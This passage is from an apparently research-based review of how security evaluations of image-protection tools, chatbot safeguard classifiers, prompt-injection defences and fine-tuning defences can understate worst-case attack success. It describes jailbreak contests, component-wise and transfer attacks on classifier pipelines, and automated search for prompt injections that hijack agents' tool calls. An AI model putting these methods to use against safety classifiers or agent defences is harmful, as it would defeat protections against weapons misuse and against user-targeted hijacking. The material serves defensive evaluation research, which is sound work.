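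A countermeasure may have appeared within a year. In *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2021), Emily Wenger, who co-led the project, said that Azure "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images that we had generated". Her team did not know why. Microsoft might have changed its algorithm, or the service might have learned from the many altered photos people had uploaded. The team then released an update that worked against Azure again.

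Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject that description because an update cannot repair photos that a tracker has already copied. They tested this by altering half of a user's photos with the original Fawkes and the other half with version 1.0. Version 1.0 alone had given complete protection against Celeb1M, but with the mixed photos protection fell to 6%.

These tests date from 2021, and Fawkes's makers have not updated it since May 2022. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports more than 840,000 downloads and says it is unclear how well the app works against current systems. BGR suggests that users give a chatbot the original and altered versions of a photo and ask whether both show the same person. But the chatbot is also a stand-in, so its answer would reveal little about whether the altered photo would fool a company's own face recogniser.

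Fawkes's makers turned to protecting art. UChicago CS's *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry* says artists asked to use Fawkes against image generators, but adapting it was not enough because an artist's style involves many more features than a face. Others still work on faces. *Protego*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues, proposes a tool against services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, which find a person's photos online from a single picture.

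### How a 2026 survey grades the evidence

*Adversarial Attacks for Good*, published in August 2026, grades image-protection tools by the access their makers had when building and checking them. White-box means the makers worked with the deployed target. Gray-box means the target shared some component with the makers' models, such as a public network, and black-box means the makers had only stand-ins. For these tools, unlike most defences, black-box is the most demanding setting.

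Of the 43 face- and privacy-protection methods in the survey's table, 37 have a black-box grade, including Fawkes and LowKey. The other six are white-box, and none are gray-box.

The black-box grade shows how a tool was tuned, but not whether anyone tried it on a real service. Fawkes and LowKey were both tried on commercial services, where Fawkes's results varied widely, but they have the same grade as tools tested only in a laboratory. The survey has a separate scale for testing, which runs from laboratory tests through tests on outside systems to sustained use. But in the table of face-protection tools, the column for that scale lists where each tool runs, for example on the user's device before upload, instead of how it was tested.

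Another scale classifies tests by what happens after the user posts the photo. It separates tests against an unchanging system from tests with routine processing, such as compression, and tests against a tracker who knows about the tool. Across all kinds of image protection, the survey finds that most evidence still comes from opponents that adapt weakly or not at all. It recommends that future tests of face-protection tools include switching to a different recogniser, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had tried five years earlier.

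### Protection built into the model

If altered photos fail because the model that processes them can change, the company that releases the model could build support for the protection into it. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) explore this for image editing, not face recognition, in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*. They train an image generator to turn protected pictures into a high-contrast pattern, so that nobody can edit them properly, and to handle other pictures as usual.

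They set four requirements for such a model. It should prevent misuse of protected pictures, work normally on unprotected ones, support the protection tools people already use, and keep its protective behaviour when someone modifies the released weights. They mostly test the last requirement. An attacker can use the public protection tool to make pairs of original and protected pictures, then fine-tune the model to recover the originals. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had trained their recogniser on similar pairs.

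Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight image generator, with one protection tool. They measured how much edits of protected pictures differed from edits of the originals, where a higher score meant stronger protection. An unmodified model scored 0.225. Basic protective training raised the score to 0.751, but one pass through the attacker's 73 training pictures removed the gain. When the researchers also simulated long attacks during training, the model started at 0.743 and scored 0.622 after 20 passes.

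The longer training made the model noticeably worse at reproducing unprotected pictures, and a second run kept a score of only 0.495. The attack also changed only one part of the model, and the researchers did not design it to defeat their new training. They describe the extra work for an attacker as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

The method also assumes the attacker cannot get an unprotected copy of the parts the company modified. A face-search company that trains its own recogniser already has such a copy and has little reason to add protection against itself.

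## An open copy of a proprietary chatbot safeguard pipeline

A chatbot company owns its model, so it can also put filters around it. Developers call the model and its filters a *safeguard pipeline*. In the basic form, an input classifier scores the user's prompt for harmfulness, the language model writes a reply, and an output classifier scores the reply in the same way. The pipeline withholds the reply if either score is too high. A harmful request has to get past both classifiers and the model's own training to refuse.

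Anthropic and OpenAI use such pipelines mainly to stop their models from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons. They keep the classifiers private, partly because details would help attackers. The research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore built an open pipeline inspired by Anthropic's. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how they attacked it. Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack its own pipeline, so there are results for both pipelines.

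### When a pipeline blocks a reply

Let q be the prompt and m(q) the model's reply. The input classifier gives the prompt a score f_in(q) between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the reply a score f_out(m(q)). With thresholds t_in and t_out, the user receives

m(q), if f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out

nothing, otherwise

Lowering a threshold blocks more attacks but also more benign requests. A pipeline's attack success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the pipeline refuses benign requests.

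Commercial pipelines can depart from this rule in two ways. A *streaming* classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it and stops it once the score reaches the threshold, so the user may see the beginning of a blocked reply. A *transcript classifier*, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, scores the prompt and reply together, so it can catch a reply that looks harmless alone but is harmful as an answer to that prompt.

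### What the open copy replaced

The open copy protects Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. For the classifiers, McKenzie's team tried several open models built to detect harmful text, and two general chat models that they prompted with a few examples to classify text as harmful or not. One of the general models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, did best. It even beat ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same base model to detect harmful text.

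*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's original pipeline, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successors. The table compares these pipelines with the open copy. The last two columns are judgements, explained in the paragraphs below.

| Part | Open copy | Anthropic's pipelines | The copy should be | Confidence |
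|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3-14B | Claude models | Easier or harder to defeat | Low |
| Classifiers | Gemma 2, prompted with examples | Models fine-tuned on synthetic data, including attacks | Easier to defeat | Fairly high |
| Refusals of benign requests | 15% of a test set | 0.38% extra refusals of real traffic in 2025; 0.05% refused in the 2026 system | Harder to defeat | High |
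| Streaming | No | Yes | Easier or harder, depending on the attack | Low |
| Classifier that reads prompt and reply together | No | Only in the later versions | Easier to defeat than the later versions | Moderate |
| Monitoring and updates | None | Both | Easier to defeat | Fairly high |

The classifiers are probably the most important substitution. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones resisted attacks better, and more training data also helped. Gemma 2 is fairly small and had no training for this task. McKenzie and colleagues expect their general conclusions to hold for stronger pipelines, but they don't make that prediction about the percentages.

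Replacing the language model may matter less. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's first contest, Claude's refusal training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Claude may still refuse more reliably than Qwen. But elaborate prompts confuse a small model more easily, and McKenzie's team had to simplify one ready-made attack so that Qwen could understand it. A stronger model might also give an attacker a more useful answer to the same prompt.

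The thresholds favour the copy. In the best pipeline, a refusal rate of 15% meant blocking any prompt that scored above about 0.047 and any reply that scored above about 0.011. McKenzie and colleagues call a 15% rate impractically high for most uses. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures, because the test set includes harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The copy would probably refuse less than 15% of ordinary traffic, but the rate seems unlikely to fall near 0.05%.

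Streaming can help either the defender or the attacker. McKenzie's team says the attack it built on a different pipeline would not work against a streaming classifier. But a streaming pipeline can reveal the start of a harmful reply before cutting it off, and an attacker might piece together several of these fragments.

McKenzie and colleagues left out transcript classifiers because a prompt that fools the input classifier might fool a transcript classifier too. But including one seems to help overall, since Anthropic's testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt when a single classifier read both sides of the conversation.

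The table compares the copy only with Anthropic's pipelines. A comparison with OpenAI's would look different, because that pipeline begins with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Even for Anthropic's pipelines, the table shows only whether each difference would raise or lower the success rate, not by how much. Since some differences would raise it and others would lower it, readers can't use the table to adjust the copy's success rate into an estimate for Claude.

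### Three success rates

The main tests used ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no plausible innocent purpose. Another language model judged each reply against the original request, and a reply counted as a success for the attacker only if it received top marks for being both specific and convincing. The attacker had many tries at each request, 40 with the most effective ready-made attack.

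| Attack on the best open pipeline | Success rate on ClearHarm |
|---|---|
| Ready-made attacks | 0% |
| Attack aimed at each part of the pipeline | 71% |
| Attack built on a different stand-in pipeline | 33% |

The 0% result shows that the copy stopped three published attacks, none of which was designed for a pipeline. It underestimated the worst case by at least 71 percentage points, and the attack gap accounts for the whole error. Attacks designed for single defences have exposed similar errors.

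For the 71% result, McKenzie's team attacked the classifiers and the language model separately and then combined the results. They assumed an attacker who could not see the classifiers' weights or scores but could tell which part of the pipeline had blocked a request. This was realistic in 2025, since an attacker could see this information with Claude Opus 4 and infer it with GPT-5. The 71% is the best result from four finished versions of the attack, so it is a fair lower bound on the copy's worst case, though a typical attempt would succeed less often. The best ready-made attack succeeded more than 71% of the time on Qwen without classifiers, so the classifiers still gave some protection.

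The 33% result best reflects the position of someone attacking a closed product. The team built the attack using Qwen3 classifiers with a much simpler prompt, then replayed it on the Gemma 2 pipeline. The attack cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $1,000 for the 71% attack, not counting earlier trial and error. It also needed only 40 queries to the target per request, so a company monitoring its product would have less to notice.

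However, the team chose the best versions of this attack by testing them on the target's individual classifiers, which an outsider usually could not do. They say an attacker could test on the whole pipeline instead, but they did not try it. Both sets of classifiers were also prompted general chat models. A company's classifiers, fine-tuned on private data, might have less in common with anything an outsider can download, and McKenzie and colleagues recommend making them different for that reason.

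None of the three figures bounds the worst case for a commercial product, because the target and copy gaps are unknown. The copy gap is especially hard to judge because the team built a pipeline inspired by Anthropic's design rather than trying to reproduce it. McKenzie and colleagues also report finding vulnerabilities in the deployed Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately. This supports the general approach but does not make 71% an estimate for either product.

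### Anthropic's contest

In Anthropic's first large test, Sharma and colleagues worked with the security company HackerOne to invite 405 people to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An estimated 183 took an active part. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the work took 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

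None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. That doesn't mean the success rate was 0%, because nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions at that level of detail. That 70% is close to the 71% that McKenzie's team reached on the open copy, but the questions and grading differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Sharma and colleagues also think the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points without being very useful. When they required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

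The system in this contest was also a stand-in of sorts. It was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The paper tested a more practical version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, against automated attacks but not human attackers. The automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them.

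A public demo in February 2025 was less reassuring. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have missed the four people who did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

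Anthropic points out that the demo made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

### Later versions

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the contest format on four versions of the pipeline, with eight questions. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

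| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the contest | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system increases computation by roughly 1%. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

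These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If every attempt had the same chance of finding a vulnerability on the production-grade system as on the one with separate classifiers, the production-grade system would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found on the two about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the exchange classifier gives about 25%. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed during the contest.

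McKenzie and colleagues accept that contests may represent attackers of low or medium skill, but warn that a time limit could make a system look much more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The pipeline was Anthropic's own, so the error came from the gap between the contest's attacks and the expert testers' attacks, not from a poor copy. Government testers have also found universal jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

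Anthropic has since removed the time limit. In its February 2026 risk report, the company says a permanent programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had circulated publicly since the programme began. It had learned of some privately and fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It has changed the classifiers repeatedly, usually running a dedicated contest before a significant change, so each result applies to a particular version.

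### Failures outside the classifiers

One report in the original contest first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how they had connected the system's parts, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged a reply. They excluded the report because the classifier had worked, which is reasonable for a test of the classifier. But an attacker on a live service with the same error would still have received the text, and an open copy would be unlikely to contain that error.

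A much larger gap became public in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a later risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. Contest participants had attacked working classifiers through another route, so even a perfect score in the contests would have revealed nothing about these conversations.

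## Twelve language-model defences tested again with stronger attacks

The open safeguard pipeline stopped every ready-made attack but failed against attacks built for it. Weak attacks, as well as testing the wrong system, can therefore make a published attack success rate far too low.

Milad Nasr, who led the Gmail study, worked with Carlini and other colleagues to attack 12 published language-model defences again in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They mostly kept the benchmark from each original paper but used stronger attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues had similarly defeated 13 published defences for image classifiers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the designers of those defences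 had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that search

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks with tools such as email. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and succeeds if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wants. AgentDojo includes fixed wordings for these instructions, and Nasr and colleagues used one of them as their *static attack*.

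In the team's search attack, a language model writes eight candidate injections, the defended agent runs on each, and a second model comments on the results and rates them from 1 to 10. The first model uses this feedback to write better candidates, with a limit of 800 queries for each of 80 test cases. On some other benchmarks the team used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model itself on the scores its attempts receive. More than 500 people also attacked defended agents in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The team checked the attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring without achieving its goal.

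The search attack differs from the static one both in responding to the defence and in getting many more tries. But it rarely needed all 800. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and model.

### Which defences need the model's weights

Nine of the 12 defences work from outside the model, so anyone who can send prompts to a closed model and see its outputs can add them. The other three change the model's weights.

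| Defence | How it works | Needs the weights? | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from the rest | No | 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% on GPT-5 Mini |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | No | 95% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69% on GPT-5 Mini |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | No | 98% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests |
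| Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers flag suspicious text | No | 90%, 94%, 71% and 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a detector model from repeating a secret key | No | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | No | 95% on Llama 3.3 70B |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Yes | 100% on HarmBench |
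| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Yes | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Yes | 96% on AgentDojo |

An outsider can therefore test Spotlighting on a commercial model without a stand-in, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. Such a test still leaves out any filters and monitoring in a product built on the same model. RPO is a partial exception, because its designers use gradients to find the added prompt, which requires the weights of some model. Anyone can then add that prompt to another model's input.

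Outsiders can test the three trained defences only on an open-weight model, so both explanations for a misleading result remain possible. Weak tests are common here too. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 defences meant to stop people from fine-tuning away a model's safety training, and finds that researchers had largely tested them against fixed attacks not adapted to the defence.

### Which models the re-tests used

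Meta-SecAlign gives the clearest evidence for the weak-attack explanation, because the defence is a model that anyone can download. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained it from Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, and Nasr and colleagues attacked a 70B version with the same base. The original attack success rate, rounded to 2%, came from 949 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, with prompt sandwiching added. Nasr and colleagues measured 4% for the static attack and 99% for the search with sandwiching, and 5% and 96% without it. Stronger attacks on a model with the same base and training therefore raised the success rate by more than 90 percentage points.

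Other tests of Meta-SecAlign also show that the measured success rate depends heavily on the attack. Its own paper reports 0.5% success for six fixed injection techniques and 47.1% for a white-box gradient search on the same 208 tasks. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf gradient search never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, while a version adapted to the defence quickly found successful injections.

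The base model matters more for the two prompt defences. Nasr and colleagues rebuilt both on AgentDojo and summarise the results as a rise in attack success rate from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with their search. Their appendix shows that the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injections.

| Base model | Static attack, no added defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Search attack, no added defence | Search attack, Spotlighting |
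|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. Someone who saw only the 1% figure would probably have credited Spotlighting with robustness that came mostly from the underlying model. The "above 95%" figure does not hold for either prompt defence on GPT-5 Mini.

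Spotlighting's original paper dates from March 2024, before any of these four models existed, so the re-test had to use different ones. MELON's paper first appeared in February 2025, when Llama 3.3 was the only one of the four that existed. Nasr and colleagues do not name the underlying model for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel. A change of model could have contributed to some of those results, but the jumps are so large that weak original attacks are more likely to be the main cause.

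### Filters and a hidden second run

PIGuard resisted the search attack better than the other filters. On Gemini it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Some of the extra safety may come from the agent getting less done. A version tuned to interrupt fewer harmless tasks might be easier to attack.

Model Armor is a proprietary Google filter, so the researchers could test it only through its outputs. Their search succeeded 90% of the time with Gemini as the base model, 82% with Llama or Meta-SecAlign and 56% with GPT-5 Mini. They attacked the actual filter, so differences between a copy and the original could not have distorted the result. The attacks did defeat Model Armor in that set-up, but a company might combine it with other protections. The search also received each filter's verdict and confidence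 score, which an attacker facing a finished product might not see.

MELON (*MELON*, 2025) runs the agent a second time on the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tool outputs, so MELON raises an alarm. It misses injections that take effect only in the run with the user's actual request.

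On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack beat the MELON defence 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. Keeping the design secret therefore reduced the search's success rate by 19 percentage points, which is much less protection than the static result suggested.

### Interpreting a difference between two systems

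These results show why evaluators need strong attacks to measure a target gap. Suppose someone cannot test Spotlighting on Gemini and uses Meta-SecAlign as the stand-in. Under the static attack, the success rates are 28% on Gemini and 1% on the stand-in, which makes the stand-in look 27 points more robust than Gemini. Under the search attack, both rates are 99%.

The possible range can be written down. Let a be the measured success rate on the deployed system and b the rate on the stand-in, both in percent, with the same defence on each. Neither worst case can be lower than its measured rate or higher than 100%, so

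a − 100 ≤ target gap ≤ 100 − b

With the static attack, a = 28 and b = 1. This difference of 27 points barely constrains the target gap, which could be anywhere from −72 to +99 points. With the search, a and b are both 99, so the gap must lie between −1 and +1. The calculation ignores sampling error and assumes that the rates cover the same goals.

The result for GPT-5 Mini is harder to interpret. With a = 47 and the same stand-in, the gap lies between −53 and +1 points, so this model may resist attacks better, or the search may have stopped too soon. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Their contest makes this plausible, because at least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours people somewhat, since many of them tried each combination and the search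 ran only once.

If a defence is robust, the rates a and b will stay low and the range will stay wide even under excellent attacks. An evaluator can then report how hard they tried, but cannot calculate the target gap from a and b.

Sometimes a low attack success rate does result from testing the wrong system. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports 0% attack success on an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The same model completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, and in one example it failed because it wrote out a plan instead of the correctly formatted tool call the software needed. An agent that can't use its tools also can't carry out an attack that depends on them. Reporting ordinary task completion next to attack success is an easy way to catch this problem.

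A capable model can also make an old benchmark uninformative. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of existing benchmark cases, and no attack succeeded, with or without defences. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 20% with the MELON defence.

Other adaptive tests have found lower attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of six of the 12 defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its genetic search, a similar kind of attack, succeeded 57.5% of the time without a defence, 52.5% with Spotlighting and 30% with MELON. Spotlighting again made little difference, but the overall rates are well below those on Gemini. A less capable agent or a less effective search could explain the gap, but it is difficult to tell which.

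### Objections to the re-tests

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, not what it would cost. A company may reasonably care about the cost, but the attacks turned out to be fairly cheap. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the search with less expensive models and estimated that all 80 cases would cost less than $200 in total, even if every search used its full budget.

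Attackers may be limited by what they know as well as by money. *SecPO* assumes that the attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data, and acknowledges that a real attacker may not. A stranger sending a malicious email to someone else's assistant may get few chances to see how it responds. The attacker could practise on their own account, but the injection would then have to work on the victim's task too.

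The 12 scores also can't be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues say. The benchmarks and attacks differ, and the Data Sentinel figure measures task accuracy instead of attack success. Results from the human contest are even less suitable for ranking. The share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% when it protected Grok 4. Each comparison used one pair of tasks and participants whose skill varied widely, so the Gemini result is weak evidence that Spotlighting makes the model easier to attack.

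A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, and static tests are reasonable evidence of whether a filter does so. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both reduced the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero. PromptGuard reduced it only to 26%, so not every defence is worth using even against static attacks.

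Nasr and colleagues also left out some promising designs, in which an agent plans all its actions before reading untrusted material. They did so because their attack could not succeed against such agents in most of the chosen scenarios. These agents can handle fewer kinds of task, but because they were left out, the study does not show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

### What the defences' authors did next

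Some of the defences' authors took part in breaking them. Chawin Sitawarin, a co-author of StruQ, ran the search attacks, and Sander Schulhoff, whose description of prompt sandwiching the study cites, helped run the human contest.

The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* cites the re-test and says the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Sizhe Chen, the first author of both *StruQ* and *Meta-SecAlign*, then led *SecPO*, which Sitawarin co-authored. The original search code was not public, so the SecPO team rebuilt it, and one of the original code's authors confirmed the reproduction.

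*SecPO* identifies two faults in Meta-SecAlign's training. The training examples contained only simple, fixed injections. The training method also penalised the model for moving too far from the undefended model's behaviour on those examples, even though that behaviour was insecure. The new method instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the injection as its reference, and it trains against injections improved over as many as 240 attempts.

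On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the rebuilt search succeeded in 81.3% of the 80 AgentDojo cases when prompt sandwiching was the only defence. Adding Meta-SecAlign's training lowered this to 78.8%, only two fewer successes. Adding the new training instead lowered it to 8.8%, or seven successes. The model still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

The 8.8% is much stronger evidence than the original 2%, because it comes from an attack that had already broken the earlier defence. It is still a lower bound, because *SecPO* reports no human contest, and in the earlier study people found attacks that the search missed. In the successful attacks the researchers examined, the injection often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. They expect future attacks to rely more on this kind of deception.

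## Moving a defence from one language model to another

The low success rate after *SecPO*'s training was measured on a single open model. A company that wanted the same protection would have to repeat the training on its own model, and could only guess from the published figure how well it would work. Three recent studies give some idea of how accurate that guess would be. They cover a defence that moved from small open models to a closed one, a recipe that its designer repeated on eight open models, and the error from using one model's loss of accuracy to estimate another's.

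### From small open models to GPT-3.5 Turbo

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, that is, train them further on the customer's own examples. A customer who slips harmful examples into that data can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) describes a defence that the company trains into the model before any customer fine-tunes it.

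The model learns to answer, in one word, whether a request or a partly written reply is harmful. When a request arrives, the software appends the question about requests and refuses if "harmful" is the more probable answer. Otherwise the model begins its reply, and the software pauses it at intervals to check the text so far with the question about replies. The higher the probability the model gives to "harmless", the more it may write before the next check, up to 32 tokens at the suggested setting.

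Jiang and Pan developed the defence on small Llama and Qwen models. To attack it, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task such as sorting news stories by topic. They also worded the harmful requests in ways absent from the defence's training data. One such wording, prefix injection, requires the reply to open with an agreeable phrase. They repeated the prefix-injection attack, with the news task, on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

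| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the news task |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 15.0% | 83.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 54.0% | 91.0% |
| Defence trained in first, then the same harmful fine-tuning | 1.5% | 91.0% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the defence removed nearly all of the attack's success and kept the accuracy that the customer gained from fine-tuning. In the same test on four open models, the attack succeeded 68% to 84% of the time without the defence and 0.1% to 7.9% of the time with it. The open-model results alone would therefore have predicted the GPT-3.5 Turbo result fairly well.

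But that prediction covers only one wording, and the most effective wording varied between models. With the news task, Llama-3.2-3B was weakest against prefix injection. Llama-2-7B was weakest against a role-play request, which succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for prefix injection. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a request that forbade the usual refusal phrases succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% for prefix injection. GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested only with prefix injection, so the 1.5% success rate may be well below its worst case.

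The test on GPT-3.5 Turbo also did not include a version given ordinary safety training instead of the defence. On the small open models, attacks still succeeded 41% to 80% of the time after such training. Ordinary safety training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall to 1.5%, though GPT-3.5 Turbo might have responded to it better than the small models did.

### What a customer could install

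Jiang and Pan did not have GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights. They ran the defence's training as one fine-tuning job and the harmful training as another. A customer can do the same wherever a provider offers fine-tuning, so a defence that changes the weights does not always need an open-weight stand-in. A customer can also add the question about the request, and use their own software to check the reply and cut it off. In this test, the software checked the reply every 16 tokens rather than at varying intervals.

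Only the provider can make every other customer start from the defended model and run the checks on all their traffic. The defence depends on this because the attacker in its threat model is a customer, who would otherwise start from OpenAI's ordinary model and leave out the checks. The provider also could not rely on the questions without the training. On Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 71.2% of the time with the questions alone, compared with 0.2% with the full defence.

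The experiment shows that the trained ability to recognise harm can survive a later round of harmful fine-tuning on a closed model. It does not test OpenAI's product, because OpenAI had not installed the defence. An honest customer who worried that data from elsewhere contained harmful examples could still use the defence.

The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo was not adaptive either. Jiang and Pan tested two attacks on Qwen, one that used training data with misleading labels such as "This is a harmless query" and one that fine-tuned the model for five times as long. Both succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. Neither attack aimed directly at the model's answers to the two check questions, the obvious target for an attacker who knew the design.

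### One recipe on eight open models

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) compares many more models, using a defence for open-weight models. A public technique called abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its refusals, and takes minutes on consumer hardware. Russinovich assumes this attack will succeed, and trains the model to behave normally as released but give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous requests once its refusals are removed. The training teaches the model to give these wrong answers under a simulated attack, and to keep refusing and stay useful without one.

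A judge model checks answers for a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail. Here, a higher rate of fatal flaws is better for the defender. Undefended models also make such errors, so the effect of the defence is the difference in this rate between the defended and undefended versions after the attack. The effects below are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | Fatal flaws, undefended | Fatal flaws, defended | Effect in points |
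|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% | +6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | +27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | +37.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% | +41.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% | +55.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | +58.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | +71.3 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | +83.9 |

Seven models met the targets that Russinovich had set in advance, and Qwen3.5-9B did not. The same recipe was nearly useless on one model and very effective on another. The size of the effect also depends on how often a model is wrong without the defence. The defended gpt-oss-20b had the third-highest rate of fatal flaws but the second-smallest effect, because it was often wrong without any defence.

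The effects are probably smaller than the judge's verdicts suggest. A specialist rechecked a sample of the verdicts, and adjusting for the disagreements cut the estimated gains roughly in half. The gains remained positive for the audited models that had met the targets. The audit did not cover Qwen3.8-27B.

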